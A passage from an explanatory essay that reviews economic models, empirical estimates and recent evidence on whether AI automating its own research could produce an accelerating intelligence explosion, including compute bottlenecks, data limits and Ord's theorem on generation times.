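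How much the queue would slow research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A good researcher can avoid some experiments by ruling out a bad idea in advance or designing one test that settles several questions. But many ideas for training models seem equally promising, and researchers can learn which ones work only by trying them.

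### When extra thinking stops helping

A standard formula covers the whole range from substitutes to complements. If $K$ is the compute available for experiments and $L$ is research labor, human or AI, then total research effort is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The Greek letter $\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company shifts its ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by one percent. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

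The table shows what happens when compute stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight, and only labor grows.

| Research labor | Effort if $\sigma = 0.5$ | Effort if $\sigma = 1$ | Effort if $\sigma = 2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, adding labor can at most double research effort. A one percent increase in labor raises effort by 0.5 percent at the start, 0.09 percent once labor has grown tenfold, and 0.01 percent once it has grown a hundredfold.

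A loop with this limit can still accelerate for a while. Suppose AI does all the labor, its labor grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, and the returns to research effort, $r$, are 3. The strength of the loop is $r$ times the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more labor. That percentage starts at 0.5, so the strength starts at $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, above the threshold of 1. When labor has doubled, the strength has dropped to 1, and from then on growth fades even though AI still does all the labor.

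Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the long-run conditions for an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the familiar rule applies and $r$ must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ equals 1, $r$ times labor's weight, $1-\gamma$, must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, no value of $r$ is high enough, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. In that case a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

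### What companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily toward compute. The data cover 27 company-years up to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. For each company-year, Whitfill and Wu compared research compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute.

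Measuring compute directly gives an estimate of 2.58 for $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If this estimate is right, the two are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

They then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. This number stays the same if research compute and the largest run both grow tenfold. With this change, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

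The same data can support opposite conclusions because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while a full-sized experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over the same period. If the price that matters is that of a unit of compute, this suggests that compute is a good substitute for labor, because buyers spend a larger share on a good substitute as it gets cheaper. If the price that matters is that of a full-sized experiment, it suggests that experiments are hard to replace, because buyers spend a larger share on something they can't replace as it gets more expensive. The conclusion depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

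The numbers are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but no one has shown that it did.

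The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the threshold that matters for an explosion. I would put little weight on any of these estimates. The more useful result is that the answer depends on one question about experiments, which researchers could investigate directly.

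Compute also affects how to interpret the historical estimates of $r$. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, come from comparing software progress with the number of people publishing in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modeling. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the highest of the 90 percent ranges runs from 1.07 to 3.21, while the other two extend well below 1.

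But those people also had more chips every year. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute, so if $\sigma$ is 1, labor's weight is one-third. Holding compute constant then cuts the effective returns to a third of $r$, or between 0.4 and 0.63, which is entirely below the threshold.

They also estimated $r$ from OpenAI's annual growth since late 2022, which they put at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, all on a logarithmic scale. Weighting compute by two-thirds and staff by one-third gives research inputs a growth rate of 1.15, so $r$ is $1.1/1.15$, or about 0.96. A third of that is 0.32. This measure leaves out ideas from other fields and from universities. For example, the residual connections in language models owe much to work in computer vision. Including outside research would probably raise $r$, because its staff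 and compute have grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

The threefold cut assumes that $\sigma$ is 1. If $\sigma$ is 2.58, there is no cut in the long run, and if $\sigma$ is near zero, the loop stalls almost immediately. An $r$ of 1.5 is therefore compatible with an explosion, a gradual slowdown or an early stop.

### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Full-sized experiments matter less if small ones predict what will happen at full size. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier. If results carry over from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, a company with enough computing power for one full-sized experiment can run a thousand useful ones instead. In the example where $\sigma$ is 0.5, ten times as many useful experiments would raise the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 20.

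But a fixed multiplier would only raise the limit, not remove it. To keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. The rapid gains in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste give some reason to expect this, but each experiment ran on a single chip, so they didn't test whether the results would carry over to a large model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions other ways around the limit, including experiments that use less computing power and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments at all.

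One well-known attempt to extrapolate from small runs went wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small models to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2022, DeepMind found that their advice called for too little data. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original models. The error made little difference at the scale OpenAI tested. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that correcting it gave a 3.7-fold saving in compute at the training budget typical of notable models in 2023.

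Gundlach and colleagues found this while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected if their separate effects had multiplied.

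Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives a 77-fold advantage at typical 2017 compute budgets and about 350-fold at those of 2023. Multiplying the 350-fold figure by 3.7 for the corrected use of data and 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold.

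Much of what looked like steady algorithmic progress may therefore have been a single invention becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. By these estimates, if a company had adopted the transformer in 2017 and already had 2023's computing power, the remaining improvements would have made its training at most about $3.7 \times 2.6 = 9.6$ times as efficient by 2023, a gain of 46 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that efficiency triples every year. The 46 percent leaves out better training data, which could explain part of the difference between 3,400 and 22,000.

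If compute stopped growing, companies would keep the gains they already had, but those gains would no longer increase on their own. A self-improving AI would need to find something as important as the transformer, and it might have trouble recognizing it, because an idea that matters enormously at full scale can look modest in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea could even make a small model worse. This seriously weakens the hope that small experiments can replace large ones.

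But their conclusion also relies on extrapolating from small runs. The transformers they trained had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the 350-fold figure is for budgets far larger than any they tested. More careful tuning might also have made the older design look better at large scale. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training language models. A company short of chips would also have a strong reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips it has.

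Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would do more to settle these questions than further analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful innovations each group finds. They also want researchers to test whether algorithms that work in small runs still work in large ones, and to measure how much software progress comes from better data. However, only a few companies can afford to test ideas at full size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper first step, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

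### Data and the cost of checking

Language models have learned mainly from text written by people, which is in limited supply. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but a model that is better than the experts may have little to learn from them.

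Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data matters for the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is actually improvement in data. They also cite a 2024 study for the view that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become the limit. If Millidge is right, some past gains won't repeat, because a company that has removed the junk from its collection of web pages can't gain as much by doing so again. It may have more room to improve the practice tasks used later in training, which AI systems could help write.

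Practice tasks work best when a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. This is also true of parts of AI research, where an agent can change some training code and see within hours whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an idea may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives an unclear result. Another model can judge the answers quickly, but Zhou's experiment showed that training against such a judge can make wrong answers more convincing without making correct ones more common. Reliable feedback is the main shortage in these fields, since AI can produce as many attempts as anyone wants.

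This could cause some AI capabilities to speed up while others slow down. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the feedback loop to speed up. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the last, as in the earlier example where $r$ was 1.5, but adds only half as much to broad ability as the previous doubling did. Efficiency then keeps accelerating, while the pace of broad progress falls by more than 40 percent with every doubling.

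If AI improved quickly only in fields where results are easy to check, its effects would still reach beyond AI companies, because much of mathematics, software and computational chemistry is easy to check. The gap between these fields and others needn't last, either. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover how to make models learn from very few examples, or keep learning while people use them. Either discovery would help most in the fields where feedback is scarce.

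A narrow acceleration could also end, as in the growth spurts described in the last section. Progress could pick up again if AI learned to improve the parts of model development that are hard to test. A company in a spurt would have trouble telling it apart from the start of an explosion, because efficiency growth accelerates at first in both cases.

### The work that still needs people

The models discussed so far treat research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If this is right, a million copies of an AI with poor judgement may not replace the few people who decide what to try.

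Cunningham and colleagues interpret METR's test on speeding up the training of a small model using Cunningham and Shetty's "apple-picking" model. In this model, an AI can pick every apple up to a certain height, so extra copies clear the lower branches sooner but never reach the top. This fits the test's results, in which the agents' gains leveled off early while people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. A more capable model might reach higher, but running the same model for longer would probably not help much.

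Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on the tasks it has mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Research tasks are complements, so both must improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. With capability gains alone, the company spreads the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

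Suppose AI can do 80 percent of the tasks. In the five-step project described earlier, this limited the speed-up to a factor of five, because extra work on four steps couldn't make up for delay on the last. Tadepalli uses a $\sigma$ of 0.61 between tasks, which lets abundant work on some of them partly compensate for scarcity elsewhere. The people can also concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. The maximum research output, relative to people working alone, is then

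$$\left(\frac{1}{1-0.8}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-0.61}} \approx 62$$

if AI labor is unlimited. At 90 percent the maximum is about 370. Some tasks could need people forever without preventing an explosion, as long as their share of the work shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli measures that speed with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. An explosion requires returns above 1 for each kind of progress, and Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that sampled each input from its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49 percent of the time. That share was near zero when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range and 85 percent when it was in the fastest fifth.

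These results suggest that the remaining human tasks are less likely to stop the loop than slow gains in efficiency are. I am not sure the time horizon can support that conclusion, because it sorts tasks by length. Choosing between two experiments may take a researcher five minutes but determine how the company uses its chips for a month. A model could handle week-long programming tasks and still make such choices badly. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the 49 percent applies only if the shortages discussed earlier don't stop the loop first.

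Good judgement and many copies may still not be enough if researchers can't divide the work. Some innovations build on others, so people or AI systems must find them in order. Epoch AI therefore asks how many researchers can usefully work at once, in addition to the two usual questions of how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress adds to research effort. A limit on that number could delay an explosion even if the other conditions held.

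### Loops through chips and revenue

Almost all of these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed. That is reasonable over a few months, but AI can also help design better chips, and companies can use the money they earn from AI to buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model such wider loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for accelerating progress covers everything that builds up over time, including algorithms, data and chips. Suppose all of these stocks grow together in suitable proportions. Progress accelerates if the rate at which the economy adds to each one then rises by a larger percentage than the stocks did. No single feedback loop has to meet this condition alone, because a gain in one area also helps the others. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*,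 fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion in the model, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

A small contribution from AI to chip research can make a fading loop accelerate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI does all software research and $r$ for software is 0.9, so the loop would fade with a fixed supply of chips. AI also does 5 percent of chip research, meaning that doubling AI labor raises the effort there by about 3.5 percent ($2^{0.05} = 1.035$). If $r$ for chips is 4, each doubling of AI labor leads to 0.9 doublings in software efficiency and $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ doublings in computing power. Both let the company run more AI researchers, so each doubling of AI labor leads to 1.1 further doublings, and progress accelerates.

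The example ignores the need for experiments. Suppose instead that $r$ is 1.2 for software and that compute has a weight of two-thirds in software research, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. With fixed chips, the effective return is only 0.4. But when computing power doubles, the company can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. If software efficiency then doubles $s$ times,

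$$s = 1.2\left(1 + \frac{s}{3}\right), \qquad s = 2$$

so every doubling of computing power eventually produces three doublings of AI labor, one from the chips and two from the software. With AI doing 5 percent of chip research, those three doublings bring $3 \times 0.05 \times 4 = 0.6$ further doublings of computing power, and the loop fades. It would speed up if AI did more than about 8 percent. A loop that shortages of compute would stop under fixed hardware can therefore continue if AI makes a fairly small contribution to better hardware. This depends heavily on the returns to chip research, and new designs help only after manufacturers have built the chips, which can take years.

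The loop through revenue needs no new algorithms. A better model earns more money, which the company spends on more chips and data to train a better model. This is already happening at individual companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending. The loop could therefore weaken if investors lost confidence, even while the models kept improving. Chips also need data centers to house them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

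The loop appears to be much weaker in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

Growth through chips and revenue would also make it harder for one system to pass crossover. The extra chips depend on the work of designers, manufacturers and construction crews, most of whom are outside the AI company. Their work could help the company's AI improve faster and faster while the AI's share of the effort fell.

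## How fast could the loop run, and where would it stop?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders an unusually direct look at the pace of AI progress. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell slowly for more than three years, but since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast. AI that had begun to speed up its own development could produce such a change, but so could several other things.

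### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" 50 percent, its loss on that word is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. A higher probability would mean a lower loss. The published figure is the average loss over all the words in a test text. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training.

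*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines to the data, in which the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Because the loss is a logarithm, a fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability a model assigns to the right word by 2 percent, for example from 50 percent to 51. A fall of 0.156 raises it by 17 percent, from 50 percent to 58.

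The contrast is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining had improved so little before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. The later model was far more capable, mainly because of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about equal while their capability scores were 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shares the loss curve of Anthropic's models and makes the same point about reinforcement learning.

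A steady supply of extra chips would not normally make the loss fall faster, because each increase in compute tends to bring a smaller improvement than the one before. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports that loss on private code went from 0.246 to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194 over three roughly tenfold increases in compute. (Magic uses a different unit from OpenAI's.) OpenAI must therefore have increased its compute unusually quickly, found better methods or data, or done some of each. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used, which Raschka would like to see.

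The measurement may also exaggerate the change. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and the chart may not correct for a new way of cutting text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some real progress and made the early line too flat, but it can't explain a bend in February 2026, almost two years later. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI may also have started training on more code, which would make its models better at predicting code without helping them as much elsewhere.

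gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that requires no AI labor. By this account OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and put chips it already had to use in bigger training runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, and the curve bends at about that time. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it.

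So far they haven't. The dates fit gw's account well, so the drop in loss is weak evidence that AI labor caused it. AI may still have helped to fix the problem, since agents were already doing some of OpenAI's research in early 2026.

Two broader capability indices do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, published by METR researchers on December 5, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If so, an older model might make up for weak prediction by reasoning at length, and a newer model with a much lower loss would then outperform it by less than we would expect from the difference in loss.

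### Rival explanations at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The blogger nostalgebraist responded in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Each company sped up once, with roughly steady progress before and after, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

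Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on every measure. Progress fit a single straight line on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at these restricted conditions. The exception fits nostalgebraist's explanation better than it fits a general speed-up in research, which should improve results on most tests.

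Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the change to chips. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself contributes less than half of the acceleration.

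The extra compute makes it harder to tell what the loop could do by itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a twofold speed-up from more labor rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, although compute shortages could still slow progress later. But if Anthropic's research compute grew along with its AI labor, the company has not tested the effect of adding labor alone.

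### The time one turn takes

Each turn of the loop takes time, however strong the loop is. An AI has to do research, and a company has to use the results to build a better system before that system can start the next round. Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time.

As Ord relates, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on these computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

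$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

so on paper computers would become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later noticed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. If the second generation of computers is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times, and so on, all the generations together take about 3.3 years if the first takes two years. If they are only two, three and four times as fast, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

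Neither version could run for long with real chips. Each doubling of chip performance has required more researchers and more money than the last, and a factory takes time to build however fast its designers think. Solomonoff's example is still useful because it includes the generation time explicitly. Jones's equation, which the earlier sections used to study acceleration, has no generation time, so every improvement in it helps the next one immediately.

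### Ord's theorem

Ord therefore describes the loop as a sequence of separate turns. Turn $n$ takes a time $T_n$ and adds an amount $\Delta A_n$ to capability. Ord proves that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

The proof has three cases. If the turn times add up to infinity, the loop can complete only finitely many turns before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that sum, however many turns there are. If the turn times have a finite sum but the gains do not, the loop completes infinitely many turns before a certain date, and capability exceeds any given level before then.

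However much each turn of the loop adds, capability can grow past every finite level in a limited time only if the turns shorten fast enough. If a system starts with a capability of 10 and squares it every six months, its capability is 100 after six months, 10,000 after a year, and a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros after five years. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential curve, but capability is still finite on every date. A second system adds only one point per turn, but its first turn takes six months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before. It passes every finite level within a year.

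A limit date can be far off. If turn $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, all the turns together take about 101 years. If turn $n$ takes $1/n$ years, the total is infinite, so there is no limit date. Even at the thirtieth turn, the lengths of the turns in the two schedules differ by less than 4 percent, so nobody could tell from the early turns which schedule a real system was following.

Continuous equations rarely produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. This requires a special form such as $dA/dt = A\log A$, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred because it avoids infinity. When the loop runs in separate turns that each take some minimum time, such growth is the normal result if gains increase fast enough.

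Ord doesn't know of anyone in the field who believes that capability will become infinite. The theorem matters because it changes the equations' predictions long before that would happen. In the earlier example where $r$, the returns to research effort, was 1.5, the first doubling of efficiency took six months and each later one took 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the thirtieth would take about three days. A company that needed three months to train each new model could keep to that schedule only if a single model brought more than 25 doublings.

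### Fast loops and slow ones

The minimum time for one turn of the loop depends on what the AI is improving. Ord lists possible loops ranging from chipmaking tools to better pretraining to changes in an agent's scaffold, and notes that many of them may take months or years per turn. Manufacturers can need years to bring new chip designs or production tools into use. For pretraining, gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for a company's largest runs, and infers a gap of five to six months between the last two major generations at OpenAI. Scaffolds change much faster; the eight-day run that improved Weco AI's research agent tried a new version about every two hours and kept roughly one a day.

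Fast loops usually improve less of the system. Changing the scaffold can organize a model's work better, but the model stays the same, and the useful changes may run out in weeks. Pretraining is slow but can improve nearly everything the model does. A company would therefore probably see many quick gains between large training runs and a bigger jump after each one.

Better algorithms can also make the slow loop faster. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, train a better one in the same time, or split the gain between speed and quality. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum that further research can't reduce, and thinks a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end there.

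An acceleration could then go through several stages. While people do most of the research, their speed determines how long each turn of the loop takes. As AI takes over their tasks, the turns get shorter and progress can speed up sharply. Once turns are only as short as training runs and experiments allow, further acceleration has to come from bigger gains per turn. Finally, these gains shrink as the remaining improvements run out. How much the system improves before then depends on how long each stage lasts.

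### A simulation of the years after full automation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) quantifies such a process. It assumes that a company has automated all its AI research and then keeps its stock of chips fixed. The company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Three quantities largely determine the results.

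| Quantity | Values in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| Returns to research effort, $r$ | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before software reaches its limit | 6 to 16 factors of ten |

Thirty copies at thirty times human speed do 900 times as much thinking. The median speed-up is only 8 because many ideas overlap and the company still has the same chips for experiments. Since 8 is close to $900^{0.3}$, this amounts to raising the quantity of labor to a power of about 0.3. The same power, $p$, appears in the rule for how the pace changes. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the next doubling takes

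$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the last one.

Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold rise in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it, as one year of progress at the recent pace. They assume that half of this progress has come from software, which means software efficiency has been doubling about every seven months. An eightfold speed-up would cut that to 27 days. Without a ceiling, the median $r$ of 1.2 would make each doubling take about 0.97 times as long as the one before, and the company would make about five years of progress in the first year. With $r$ at 0.4, each doubling would take 1.37 times as long as the one before, and the first year would bring 1.7 years of progress. With $r$ at 3.6, the equation would give infinite efficiency after about six and a half months, so the result would depend on the ceiling.

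Davidson and Houlden model the ceiling by subtracting a constant from $r$ at every doubling, so that $r$ reaches zero when software can improve no further. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the possible doublings. The acceleration ends at that point, after software has improved by a factor of between 10 and about 500, but progress stays fast for much longer. Davidson and Houlden chose the constant subtraction for convenience, and the acceleration would last longer if the ceiling had little effect until software got close to it.

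They then ran the model many times with values drawn from the whole range of each quantity.

| Progress at the recent pace | Probability that it fits into one year | Probability that it fits into four months |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Roughly three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 from o3. Davidson and Houlden illustrate six years of progress with a company that goes from 30,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent ones that think 120 times as fast. They thought thirty years of progress in one year was out of reach without an entirely new approach to AI.

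The four-month figures are the hardest to accept. The basic model leaves out the time needed to train each new generation, and four months is about as long as one large training run takes today. Three years of progress in that time would have to come from a single new model or from much faster loops, such as scaffolding and fine-tuning. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which the company uses some of its gains to shorten training runs, and found that the general conclusion about a full year still held.

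Their other assumptions could make the estimate too slow or too fast. The stock of chips would probably keep growing, which would add to progress. But they also assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks, and that thinking can replace experiments to a moderate degree. If it can't, a shortage of compute would stop the loop much earlier. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The model is most useful for showing that a strong loop with a distant ceiling could still take months or years to reach superintelligence.

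### How much room is left?

The least certain number in the simulation is how much more efficient training could become before reaching a limit. Davidson and Houlden start from a model trained with $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations and estimate that its training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They guess that better data and better learning algorithms could add another two to twelve orders of magnitude beyond the human brain.

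Some of this room exists. Magic reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading models with downloadable weights, using about a fiftieth of the training compute, a gain of about 1.7 factors of ten. The result shows that widely used methods were still far from the limit in 2026, but not whether the limit is six or sixteen factors of ten away.

Past estimates of algorithmic progress may be too optimistic for a company with a fixed supply of chips, because methods such as the transformer become more valuable as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the error to be small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months and their training runs grow little in that time. The error could be much larger in studies that compare methods a decade apart. Davidson asks the companies to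 publish the data that would settle how large it is.

Easy improvements to data may run out before easy improvements to algorithms do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, newer data made training 12 times as efficient (a gain of about 51 percent a year), while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (about 24 percent a year). The models were tiny by current standards and the tests were fairly easy, so the proportions could be different at a leading company. If they are similar, a self-improving AI would have to keep finding better text or writing its own, since better algorithms alone would bring much slower progress.

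Chips also have physical limits, but these hardly matter over a few months, because a company has to work mainly with the chips it already owns.

A ceiling can be almost invisible until a system gets close to it. In the simplest equation with a ceiling $K$,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

a system at 1 percent of its maximum grows at 99 percent of the rate it would have without any ceiling. At 10 percent of the maximum it still grows at 90 percent of that rate. If capability doubled about every six months, getting from 1 percent to 10 percent would take around 20 months, and in noisy data the slowdown would be easy to miss.

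### Several curves through the same points

Data on acceleration have the same problem. Suppose an AI company's pace of progress was 1 in October 2025 and 2 in October 2026. This simplifies METR's finding about Anthropic, which was an average over the year with a wide margin of error. The table extends the two points in four ways.

| How the pace changes after October 2026 | Pace reaches 4 | Pace reaches 10 |
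|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | Never | Never |
| It rises by 1 every year | October 2028 | October 2034 |
| It doubles every year | October 2027 | Early 2029 |
| The time needed for a fixed amount of progress keeps falling by the same number of days | April 2027 | August 2027 |

The last row shows the kind of growth that goes to infinity in the continuous equations. Progress that took twelve months in 2025 takes six months a year later, and would take no time by October 2027. The time each generation takes would prevent that, but by the summer of 2027 the company could still be progressing ten times as fast as in 2025. The first row is closest to nostalgebraist's reading of the data, a single jump followed by steady progress.

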